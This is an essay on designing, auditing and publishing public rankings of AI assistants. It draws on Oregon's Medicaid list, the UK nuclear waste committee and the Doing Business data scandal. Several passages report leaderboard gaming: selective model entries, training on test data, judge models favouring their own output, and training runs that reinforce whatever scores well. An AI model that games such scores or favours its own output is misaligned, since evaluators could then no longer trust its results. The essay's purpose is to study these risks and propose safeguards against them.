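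The Shanghai ranking has this problem. Saisana and D'Hombres found that it reliably identified the very best universities, but its indicators measure only research, so a university's robust position doesn't help a student looking for good teaching. The question itself can also be framed wrongly. The city is comparing three AI assistants, but some residents might prefer more people answering the telephone.

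Andrea Saltelli, who worked on both the OECD handbook and the 2011 university study, proposed a broader check, called sensitivity auditing, with several colleagues in 2013. It examines the whole process behind a number, including who asked for it, why, and which assumptions nobody wrote down. Its seven rules include looking for mathematics used mainly to impress and for uncertainty played down or exaggerated to suit an argument. Another rule is to "do the right sums", because a correct calculation can answer the wrong question.

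In the city's case, auditors would ask which demands the editors dropped because they were hard to test, who chose the test conversations, and why the comparison includes no alternative to AI. Assembly members who dissented would be good people to ask, since they know what the majority left out.

Sensitivity auditing relies on judgement and has no natural end, so two auditors can reach different conclusions, and a losing supplier can always find another assumption to question. The city could set a deadline for objections and promise a written answer to each. That wouldn't guarantee that someone notices the missing languages, but it would give the people affected a chance to point them out.

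### What to publish with a score

Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative set-ups in advance, repeating each one unchanged, and reporting how much both the overall score and the individual verdicts change. Ayyagari asks for at least five runs per judge model, results from more than one judge, and a list of neighbouring ranks that the data can't separate. Ranks can be presented as they are in *One prompt is not enough* (2026), which redraws the tasks and prompts of a leaderboard 1,000 times and gives each model's average rank with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

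A score based on deliberation also has to show whether each system meets the assembly's conditions. The invented city could publish the following:

| What to report | The city's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Floors | Only B meets the limit on crisis failures |
| Separate results | All nine percentages, each with its number of conversations and margin of error |
| Choices varied | Every scale, set of weights and rule on the list, and the reasons for excluding others |
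| Range of ranks | Without the floor, each assistant can come anywhere from first to last, depending on the weights |
| Smallest change that reverses the result | With equal weights, just over 2 more points on recourse put B ahead of C |
| Most influential choices | Between B and C, the scale and the weights matter equally (total index of two thirds each) |
| Repeatability | The share of grades that change when the same judge model grades again, and the order under a second judge model |
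| Not measured | Demands of the assembly that no indicator covers |

The city should show the range next to the rank wherever it publishes the rank, because few people will open a technical appendix. It should also decide beforehand what to do if two assistants meet every floor and the results don't show which is better. It could call them tied and buy the cheaper one.

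## Comparing the score with the participants' own judgement

A ranking can stay the same under every recalculation and still not be what the assembly wanted. The organisers can test this by showing members the calculated ranking and asking whether it reflects what they meant.

It is better for members to judge the assistants before they see the calculated ranking, because some will probably defer to it. In the invented city, each member could read whole conversations with the three assistants, labelled only with letters, and rank the assistants. The organisers would then reveal the calculated ranking and ask everyone who disagreed with it to explain why. A member might have noticed something that no indicator measures, such as a condescending tone, or might object to a trade-off in the formula.

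Made-up profiles bring out objections to trade-offs more quickly. With the assembly's average weights (30, 20 and 50), B scores 88.5. An assistant that answered every question correctly and always explained recourse, but failed 23 in every 100 people in crisis, would also score 88.5. Members who think one is better are rejecting the formula, since nobody can dispute the test results of an imaginary product. It also has no maker, so members can ask for a change to the formula without favouring a company. The city should decide beforehand how many objections will make it revise the score.

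### Oregon's list of treatments

The closest precedent comes from Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. States short of money usually saved by covering fewer people. Oregon wanted to cover more people and pay for fewer treatments, and in 1989 its legislature created a Health Services Commission to rank treatments from most to least important. The commission had eleven members: five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker, and four representatives of people who buy and use health care. The legislature would decide how far down the list to fund treatments, but it could not change the order.

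In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman describe the plan, which they worked on as state officials. The commission held twelve public hearings, and facilitators at about 50 community meetings around the state looked for values that people agreed on. A telephone survey asked 1,001 Oregonians how much various conditions, such as shortness of breath or hearing loss, affect a person's overall health. Hundreds of specialists estimated how well each treatment worked, mostly from clinical experience, because most of the figures were not available in published studies.

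The commission then ranked pairs of conditions and treatments by a formula that was, in essence:

cost per unit of benefit = cost of treatment / (improvement in health × years the improvement lasts)

Improvement was measured on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), and the cheapest benefits went to the top of the list. Of the three kinds of public input, the formula used only the survey, leaving out what people had said at the hearings and meetings.

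Oregon's preliminary list dates from May 1990, according to Education Week's *Child Advocates Take Aim at Ore. Health-Care Plan* (1990). It ranked treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking above treatments for very serious illnesses. In another odd result, surgery for ectopic pregnancy ranked just below capping a tooth, even though an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb, can kill the woman. The physician David Hadorn published the figures behind this result in 1991.

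| Treatment | Improvement | Years it lasts | Cost | Cost per unit of benefit | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tooth cap | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | $117.60 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $117.80 | 372 |

(The cost per unit for the tooth cap comes from unrounded figures.)

One operation cost as much as 105 tooth caps. The ranking therefore meant only that 105 caps do about as much good as one operation, not that a tooth matters more than a woman's life. The commissioners might have rejected that claim too. Anyone who shows participants a ranking should first explain what a higher place means.

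All the commissioners, doctors or not, found that the list conflicted with their own judgement, and they dropped the formula. For the next list, in 1991, they sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories mainly by what the public had said. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, maternity care second, comfort care seventh and infertility services fifteenth. Within each category, they ordered treatments by effectiveness and cost. They then moved individual treatments "by hand" wherever the result still looked wrong. The list had more than 700 lines, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), the state planned to pay for the first 587.

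Oregon needed federal permission, and in August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services refused it because, it said, the method conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The survey had asked the general public how bad it is to live with various limitations, and people without a disability may underrate the lives of people who have one. This could matter in the ranking of categories, where treatments that prevent death without full recovery came third. A patient who would survive with a disability therefore had a lower priority than one who would recover completely.

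The commissioners did not think their method was biased, but they reluctantly removed the survey results. The federal government approved a revised plan in March 1993. DiPrete and Coffman write that many of the public's values still reached the final list through the commissioners' own judgement. That judgement is harder for an outsider to check than a survey.

The refusal also shows the limits of asking participants whether a ranking reflects what they meant. They may sincerely say yes even if the ranking discriminates against people who did not take part, so it also needs a separate legal check.

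### Bad data or a bad formula

DiPrete and Coffman blame the formula, which in their view could measure what it costs to remedy a condition but not how important it is to treat it. Hadorn gave a similar explanation, the "rule of rescue", which is the duty people feel to save someone whose life is in danger, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

The pattern of the errors suggests a fault in the formula rather than random mistakes in the data. The strange results mostly put cheap treatments for minor conditions above expensive ones for grave conditions, while random mistakes would have misplaced treatments in both directions. In 2006, the commission adopted a formula again. This one included a weight for importance, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care, as well as ratings for suffering, effects on other people and effectiveness. Cost was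 used only to break ties. The commissioners apparently had no objection to formulas as such once importance was part of the calculation.

The other explanation is that the data were too poor for the formula to work. *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, by Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The 1990 list was meant to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, but its rank correlation with the published estimates was −0.08, or almost none. A later list had a correlation of 0.39, even though the commission had by then given up the formula. Published estimates exist for only some treatments, so these figures don't describe the whole list, but they are hard to explain if the 1990 data were good.

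I think both explanations are right. The data were too poor for the 1990 list to be a fair test of the formula, but better data would not have removed the conflict with the rule of rescue. Even with accurate figures, enough tooth caps would still have outweighed an operation that saves a life. The commission could have separated the two problems by showing its members pairs of treatments whose costs and benefits everyone accepted. If members still disliked how the formula ranked them, that would have shown that the problem lay in the formula.

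The effect on patients was smaller than one would expect from the argument. The funded treatments made up about 90 per cent of the cost of the whole list, because much of the expensive care ranked high. The 2006 formula changed the order considerably but barely changed which treatments went unfunded. A city that only wants to know which assistants are acceptable can likewise ignore many disagreements about their exact order.

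### The UK's radioactive waste committee

Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) compared its scores with its members' own judgement. The government appointed the committee in 2003 to recommend a long-term solution for the waste that would also inspire public confidence, after decades of attempts to find one had failed, partly because of local opposition. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how the committee scored the options and also judged each one as a whole.

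The committee considered 14 options for seven kinds of waste. The options included above-ground stores, deep boreholes and geological disposal (burying the waste deep underground). Specialists scored each option on 27 detailed criteria. The committee then set the weights in public, drawing on the views of four citizens' panels, other stakeholders, schools and discussion groups. It used swing weighting, in which each weight reflects how much the difference between the top and bottom of a scale matters, so its weights were closer to trade-off rates than to statements of importance. Security and safety over the first 300 years each got a weight of 23.3 per cent, and flexibility and the burden on future generations each got 16 per cent.

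The committee's weighted scores left out cost and safety beyond 300 years. The scores covered only 300 years because stores last for a limited time and disposal is permanent, although some of the waste stays dangerous for much longer. The committee assessed safety after that period separately and tested the influence of cost after the scoring.

A few weeks later, the members discussed each option as a whole. Each member named a provisional favourite for each kind of waste, and they questioned one another about their reasons. Then they compared the two results.

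| Subject | Scores | Judgement of whole options | What the committee did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most wastes | Geological disposal beat storage | A large majority preferred geological disposal | Recommended it, with secure storage in the meantime |
| Stores with current protection | Ranked lowest | No support | Rejected them as a long-term solution |
| Keeping the underground site open for centuries | Slightly better than closing it early, for most wastes | Members disagreed | Stated a preference for early closure, but made no recommendation |
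| Boreholes for plutonium and spent fuel | Well behind other forms of disposal | Some members' favourite | Left them open as a possible alternative |

The disagreements between the scores and the members' own judgement were useful because the members could trace their causes. A site left open scored well because some specialists thought it gave future generations even more flexibility than a store would, but most of the committee doubted that anyone would ever take the waste out again. If the open site got a low score for flexibility, early closure came out ahead. The boreholes ranked low because the technology was still developing, so their ranking might change. For waste from dismantled reactors, many members preferred shallow burial near the existing sites, while the scores favoured deep disposal as well. The specialists had assumed that coastal erosion could be serious, but the members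 had assumed that it would not affect the sites.

Flexibility sometimes seemed to matter much more in discussion than its weight of 16 per cent implied. The committee calculated that the weight would have to reach about 35 per cent before storage scored higher than geological disposal, so a moderate increase would not have changed the main result.

CoRWM's members wrote the recommendations by debating a draft clause by clause, rather than taking them directly from either method. They regarded the scoring as an aid to thinking. Since the public had mostly favoured keeping the site open, the committee consulted them on this again. The members then unanimously preferred early closure, but left the choice to further debate, including with the communities that might host the site. One member still had a fundamental concern that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of disposal.

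The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people set the weights and judged the whole options, and they had already seen the scores when they judged. *Nuclear risk management on stage*, by analysts who had worked on the scoring, calls the recommendations "remarkably well-received", but environmental groups mostly opposed geological disposal as the final solution. However, the government still upholds the recommendations, which is more than earlier attempts achieved. A city could improve on the procedure by having the members judge the assistants before they see any scores.

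### Majorities that contradict each other

Sometimes the score and the participants disagree although the data are good, the criteria are complete and nobody has changed their mind. Suppose the invented assembly says that an assistant is acceptable only if it is accurate enough and explains recourse well enough. The members fall into three equal blocs when they judge one assistant:

| Bloc | Accurate enough? | Explains recourse well enough? | Acceptable? |
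| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds of the members think the assistant is accurate enough, and two thirds think it explains recourse well enough. The assistant therefore passes if the score is based on the majority view on each requirement, but two thirds of the members would reject it. This happens even though each member's views are consistent and the score is calculated correctly.

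Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It gets worse with more requirements. If there are ten requirements, the members could split into ten equal blocs, each dissatisfied with the system on a different one. Then 90 per cent of the members would be satisfied on each requirement, but nobody would accept the system.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule removes the problem entirely. A rule can't always produce a complete and consistent set of answers for the group if it has to work for any consistent set of opinions, count all members equally, and settle each connected question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. Organisers therefore have to choose between adding up the members' judgements on each requirement and adding up their verdicts on the whole.

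The better choice depends on why the members disagree. If they disagree about facts, judging the requirements separately can be more reliable. Suppose an assistant meets both requirements, and each member has a 70 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, independently of everything else. An assembly of 100 will then almost certainly have a majority saying that each requirement is met. But a member accepts the assistant only if they judge both requirements correctly, and the chance of that is 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). Fewer than four in ten such assemblies would have a majority for accepting the assistant.

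If the members agree on the facts but disagree about how good the assistant must be, this argument doesn't apply, and I would give more weight to their overall verdict. A city can hardly claim the assembly's approval for an assistant that most members would reject. In either case, the organisers can find the problem only if they record each member's answers to all the questions, because separate totals for accuracy, recourse and acceptability would look like a mistake.

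### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Epoch AI has compared its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, with people's judgement of complete pieces of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models tasks from Epoch's daily work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied on the index, but Hong's grades averaged 82 per cent for Fable and 65 per cent for Astra. No model met the employee standard on any task.

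*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, a month earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent on such tasks, although *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put GPT-6 Astra ahead on the index at the time. In the later round, there was instead a large difference on the tasks despite a tie on the index.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use tools. Benchmark questions with one correct answer would reveal little of the weaknesses seen in the November test, where the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

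The 17-point gap is only a rough measure, because the October round had just 11 tasks. Two tasks on which one model got full marks and the other got nothing would produce an 18-point gap. The tasks also reflect the needs of one research organisation. The graders used a detailed marking scheme, so their result is a score too, but they were grading finished work and knew what they needed. The invented city could similarly have assembly members and front-line staff grade complete conversations, including ones in which a resident rambles, changes the subject or mentions a crisis only in passing.

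### Asking AI stand-ins instead of people

Bringing an assembly back is expensive, and a developer may release a new version of an assistant every few months, so it is tempting to ask AI models to answer for the members.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 746 American participants in November 2026. An AI agent interviewed each participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents about how to divide a budget between four AI safety priorities. Another model drafted the group's decision. The participants also tried two alternatives, each on a different topic. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents. In the other, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

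Participants rated taking part themselves at an average of 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, being represented by an agent at 6.9, and the single model at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire after each process. It was 58 per cent when participants compared all three processes directly, and only 40 per cent in ratings during the discussions.

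We can't tell from these figures whether an agent would judge a ranking the same way as the person it represents. Participants generally thought that their agents had represented their opinions accurately, but other results count against using agents for this check. In an earlier experiment, the researchers simulated the people as well as the agents and had them write policies in words. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity. Simulated people like these would probably approve the city's ranking too.

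The agents' influence also depended on things that have nothing to do with the merits of an opinion. In 5,947 simulated discussions, the group's budget ended up closer to a person's wishes if that person had told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, while those built on Mistral Large had less. The choice of model would also matter if a stand-in and one of the assistants used the same one. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so the stand-in might well favour that assistant.

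People can also change their minds while they take part. Participants in the direct discussion moved an average of 15.4 percentage points of the budget between priorities, compared with 13.9 when an agent represented them. The difference is small, but an agent that relies on an earlier interview can't reflect what the person would have learned in the discussion. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

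Before relying on stand-ins, the city would have to test them against real answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes one way to do this. The testers give a model a description of a group, such as young urban women in the United States, and the group's answers to some survey questions. The model predicts what share of the group chose each answer to a question it has not seen, and the testers compare the prediction with the real shares. They also check whether the predictions are equally accurate for different groups. The framework's description gives no results, and Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, calls this work early stage.

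A model can predict a group's answers correctly without representing its members. If half the assembly accepts the ranking and half rejects it, a model could predict a 50–50 split and be wrong about every person. The city would know how many members objected, but not which ones or why. With Columbia DAPLab's *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, researchers can test predictions for individuals and check whether simulated people become stereotypes or drift towards the average.

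The city could run its own test at little extra cost. It would interview the members, have the stand-ins predict what each person would think of the ranking and why, and then ask the members themselves. If the predictions were good, the stand-ins could check minor updates to the assistants and alert the organisers when something seemed wrong. They could also try out the questions before the assembly meets, to find confusing ones. But the members should still judge the first ranking themselves, and any later one based on new criteria or weights.

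## Publishing the score under pressure from those it rates

A city that publishes its ranking of AI assistants gives their makers a reason to influence the ranking. The city wants them to do this by improving their products, but they can also supply flattering data, argue for a method that suits them, or put pressure on the people who do the calculations. The World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business, faced pressure on its data, method and staff, and the Bank closed it in 2021.

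### A ranking worth climbing

In 2019 the World Bank's Doing Business index covered 190 countries and 41 indicators, such as the time it takes to start a company. The Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal* reports that the Bank used the index as a condition or a measure of success for $15 billion in loans, that Rwanda set up a government unit to raise its score, and that Narendra Modi campaigned for re-election in India on his country's rise in the index.

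The data were easy to dispute. Experts in each country answered questions about an imaginary firm that obeyed every rule, and Bank staff debated and edited the answers with input from governments. Outsiders therefore had little to check a disputed figure against.

### Chile and the changes of method

In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the political motives of staff might have tainted the report, and he apologised to Chile. The country's rank had fallen under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, risen under her conservative successor and fallen again when she returned. In his blog post *Doing Business*, Romer recalculated the ranking using only the variables available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. Chile fell 5 places in his version, compared with 21 to 23 places in the published rankings. Within days Romer withdrew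 the suggestion of manipulation, and he left the Bank later that month.

In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa made a similar comparison for many countries back to 2006. The gap was usually much smaller than Chile's. They doubt that anyone plotted against Bachelet, but point out that staff knew roughly how a new measure would affect each country when they adopted it. They argue that if a change had put Chile first instead of 57th, the team would surely have looked at it again.

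Shanta Devarajan, the senior director who oversaw the report, defended the changes in the World Bank's *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business*. An outside review in 2013 had asked for broader indicators, and the Bank had consulted academics, governments and its own board before adopting them. Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the rankings, also cited the review in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018). Devarajan added that nobody should compare ranks from before and after a change of method. He was right that one country's fall in the rankings doesn't make a change suspect, but governments and newspapers were bound to compare ranks across years.

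The Bank then commissioned an audit. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, checked the survey answers behind the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions for Chile and twelve other countries, and found no manipulation. Of eleven major changes in method, eight lowered Chile's result on the indicator concerned, two raised it and one had no effect. Together they lowered Chile's overall score, which runs from 0 to 100, by 2.7 points, and the average country's by 2.3. This makes a plot against Chile look unlikely, but it doesn't explain the fall in rank. The countries ranked near Chile may have lost less than the average.

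Morck and Shou also concluded that the Bank's layers of review made it "exceedingly improbable" that anyone could manipulate one country's data. When they delivered their report in June 2018, Bank staff had already manipulated a country's data in the 2018 edition, which the audit did not cover.

### China, Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan

Staff reported the alterations internally in June 2020. That August, the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) announced a pause in publication and a review of five editions. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers examined 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs what happened almost day by day.

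In the autumn of 2017, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. China was about to drop from 78th to 85th. A leader of the team approved the report for printing on 16 October, but over the next three days Bank officials tried several ways of raising China's rank.

| Proposal | Effect | What happened |
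| --- | --- | --- |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | China would rise to 70th | Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, rejected it for political reasons |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average | China would rise, but so would other countries | Devarajan advised against it |
| Change three of China's data points | China stayed at 78th | The Bank published it |

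The method of averaging two cities applied to eleven large countries, so a new rule could not help China alone. The team's leaders therefore looked for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" elsewhere. One of the three figures concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had the same law, so giving China more credit for it would not change any other country's score.

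Two years later Jordan was about to top the list of most improved countries. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who now directed the department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A check found that Jordan's data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also ordered the team not to count three reforms in Azerbaijan, because he suspected its government of influencing the experts who supplied the data. The team had confirmed most of Azerbaijan's reforms.

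The Bank published corrections in December 2020. According to Udayavani, Saudi Arabia's rank in the 2020 edition changed only from 62nd to 63rd, and Azerbaijan's from 34th to 28th. But Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that Saudi Arabia also lost its title as the most improved country, while Azerbaijan joined the top ten improvers. A small alteration can therefore affect a country's publicity even if it barely changes its main ranking.

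Changing a method and altering data need different safeguards. A new method applies the same rule to every country and anyone can read it, so the publisher has to control when and why the method changes. Altering data changes one country's entry under the same method, and outsiders can't detect the change unless someone keeps the original answers and a record of every edit.

A sound scoring method can still be introduced for a bad reason. Shortly before the 2020 edition appeared, Djankov brought forward a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Bank management considered the new scoring technically sound and found that staff had applied it consistently. The change was objectionable because Djankov knew how it would affect Azerbaijan's score when he chose the date.

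### Who was responsible

The people named in the investigation disputed its account. Georgieva, by then the IMF's managing director, said in a statement published by the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Bloomberg's *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021) describes a longer reply, in which she wrote that she had asked staff to check every data point and learned only later that they had changed some of China's. She denied that the capital increase had anything to do with it.

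Devarajan said he never felt any pressure. According to Rappler, he also said the lawyers had used only half of what he told them. Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president in 2017, suggested that his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction. The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators did not believe him, because emails and building records contradicted his account.

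The IMF's board examined the case and expressed full confidence in Georgieva, concluding that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she played an improper role (quoted in Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). Responsibility therefore remains in dispute, but the evidence that staff altered the data improperly is much stronger. A review by the Bank's own management had already found that neither the method nor any new information justified the changes. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020) reports that 9 of the 15 team members interviewed by internal auditors had felt pressure to manipulate data, and 8 said they had done so.

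When senior officials repeatedly ask about one country and hold up the printing, staff can guess what the officials want without an explicit order. A rule against ordering false data would not have covered most of the conduct the investigators describe.

### The replacement

The World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business on 16 September, the day it released the investigation. Its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), draws on surveys of firms as well as experts. The World Bank's *B-READY 2024 report* covers ten topics and scores countries separately on their regulations, their public services and how efficiently things work in practice. It sorts countries into groups instead of relying on one overall list. The World Bank also publishes a manual of procedures and safeguards.

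The World Bank's B-READY started with 50 economies in 2024. *Business Ready 2025* covers 101, with a fuller edition planned for 2026. *Economies covered by B-READY* sets a target of about 180 by 2027.

Publishing three scores makes it harder for those rated to influence a single headline result, but there is still demand for one. Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey* led with the winners of the three categories: Hungary, Estonia and Singapore. The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (January 2026) quoted an official who welcomed his country's overall place among the 101 rated. If readers will combine the results anyway, the publisher might do better to explain which combinations make sense.

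### When the rated party supplies the data

Bank staff collected the answers for Doing Business themselves, but the magazine *US News & World Report* ranks American universities partly on figures that the universities submit. Columbia University shared second place in 2022 when Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, compared its figures with public records. Columbia had reported that 82.5 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but it later admitted errors and put the share at 57 per cent. It declined to submit data for the next ranking, so *US News* used other sources and placed it 18th.

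Thaddeus could check the class sizes because Columbia's course directory was public. Nobody outside an AI company can check its internal test results this way, so a city should run its own tests.

### AI developers and public leaderboards

Even when the rater runs the tests, a developer can choose which version of its model to enter. LMArena ranks AI models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected, and tightened the rules.

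*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. LMArena replied that every developer may submit models for testing, so a company that submits more is not being unfair to the others. But equal access does not remove the bias if developers can publish their best result and drop the rest.

The invented city's floor shows how large this bias can be. An assistant that fails 6 per cent of people in crisis breaches the limit, but it has a 34 per cent chance of passing a test of 200 conversations. If its maker may enter five equally good versions, each tested on new conversations, the chance that at least one passes is:

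1 − (1 − 0.34)⁵ = 0.87

The city should therefore make developers name the version before testing, publish every attempt, and buy only the version it tested.

Access to test material can also help a developer raise its score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of LMArena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. A developer that trains this way may improve its product for LMArena's users, but the gain is weaker evidence of how the model would serve anyone else.

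Funding can create the same problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by Epoch AI, and had access to many of its problems and solutions. This became public in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced a record result on the test. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

### Safeguards and what they cost

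| Safeguard | What it guards against | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the method before seeing results | Choosing a rule for the party it favours | An error that emerges late has to wait for the next edition |
| Log every change to the data, with a name and a reason | Quiet alterations | Slower production, and people can invent reasons |
| Run old and new methods side by side | Mistaking a new method for progress or decline | Testers have to keep taking the old measurements |
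| Seal the test items | Training on the test | The public can't inspect them |
| Fund the score independently | Dependence on those it rates | Someone else has to pay, and may want influence too |
| Give a right of reply | Uncorrected errors and private lobbying | Delay, and an advantage for companies with more staff |
| Set an expiry date | A score that outlasts the public's views | Another assembly, and a break in the series |

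The Bank's internal audit provides unusually good evidence that the log is useful. Staff made 112 changes to the data of three editions after colleagues across the Bank had received the draft for comment. Nine lacked a properly documented reason, and the team later reported the same nine as irregular. Signatures worked less well, since five of the nine had passed all three layers of the team's review. But once staff know that a missing reason will attract attention, they can write one. They could have used the disputed Chinese law as a respectable excuse, for example, so someone independent has to read the log.

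The proposed remedies also conflict. Bank management promised to send late changes to everyone who had received the draft, at least two weeks before publication. Machen and colleagues suggested keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final. More readers can catch more alterations, but anyone with the data and the formula can calculate the ranks and start lobbying. The city could show each maker only its own assistant's answers and grades, and give the full data to an outside auditor.

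Freezing the method for each edition is better than freezing it permanently. After the Rana Plaza factories in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, the Bank began to reward countries for enforcing building safety, which a permanent freeze would have ruled out. The team usually announced a change in one edition and applied it in a later one, but this was only a custom, and when Djankov broke it, nobody could point to a written rule.

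When the Bank changed a method, it recalculated only one earlier year. Morck and Shou recommend adding new indicators instead of redefining old ones, and publishing a separate ranking based on the parts that have stayed the same. Devarajan objected that the Bank no longer collected some of the old data. AI testers can avoid this problem more easily by keeping their old conversations and running them again.

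Independence also depends on what else the publisher sells. The Bank advised governments for a fee, sometimes on improving their Doing Business results, and Saudi Arabia was a major client. Machen and colleagues warn that these fees could look like payment for a better rank. A testing company that also helps developers raise their scores would have the same conflict of interest.

Those who are rated should still be able to complain. The investigators did not fault Chinese officials for complaining, and a maker may be the first to notice that a judge model misread an answer. The city should set everyone the same deadline for written complaints, before it releases the ranks, and publish the complaints with its replies. Its staff also need someone to turn to outside their chain of command. Some of the Bank's consultants feared that if they objected, they would lose their contracts and with them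 the right to stay in the United States.

An expiry date protects the public's part in the score. Frazier and Reddie want a new panel for every cycle, chosen at random so that nobody can pack it with allies. The city might let its criteria, weights and floors lapse after two years unless a new assembly renews them. It should set the date at the start. Otherwise, a maker that dislikes the floor on crisis handling could lobby for an early review.

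### Secret tests and public checking

Frazier and Reddie propose sealed cases, which make it harder to train a system for the test but also keep the public from checking that the test reflects what they asked for. Residents can't tell, for example, whether any of the 200 crisis conversations involves a person who only hints at suicide if all of them are secret. But if the city publishes them beforehand, B may have scored 98 per cent only because its maker trained it on the answers.

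The city can publish the criteria, the grading instructions and a few sample conversations from the start. Several assembly members, including some who dissented, could read the sealed set of conversations in confidence and report whether it covers the recommendations. Before testing, the city could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone edited it. When the city releases the file, anyone could confirm it is the one the city sealed. The members still have to read the conversations because the fingerprint can't show whether they are any good.

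After the test, the city should release the conversations along with the assistants' answers, and write new conversations for the next round. Writing them costs money, and the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. To tell whether a score rose because the assistant improved or because the test got easier, the city can also run last year's version of the assistant on the new conversations, if its maker still offers it.

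Reusing the old questions in secret would be cheaper but offers less protection than it seems to. When an assistant runs on its maker's computers, the maker receives every test question. A contract can forbid the maker to keep them, but the city would struggle to enforce it. After the first test, secrecy might hide the questions more from residents than from the company the city is testing.

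## Using the score to train AI systems

A city uses a score to choose between finished assistants, but a developer can also use it as a training target, meaning a measure that a model is trained to raise. This gives the public's criteria more influence than a ranking does, because training changes how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. It also makes flaws in the score matter more. The city applies its formula to three products, while a training run can apply it to more than 100,000 answers and reinforces whatever scores well, including answers the assembly would have rejected.

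### How criteria become a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning with a rubric, a list of written criteria for judging an answer. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge model decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. A formula combines these verdicts into one number, the reward.
4. The training program makes answers with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

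The standard formula is a weighted sum. A common training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

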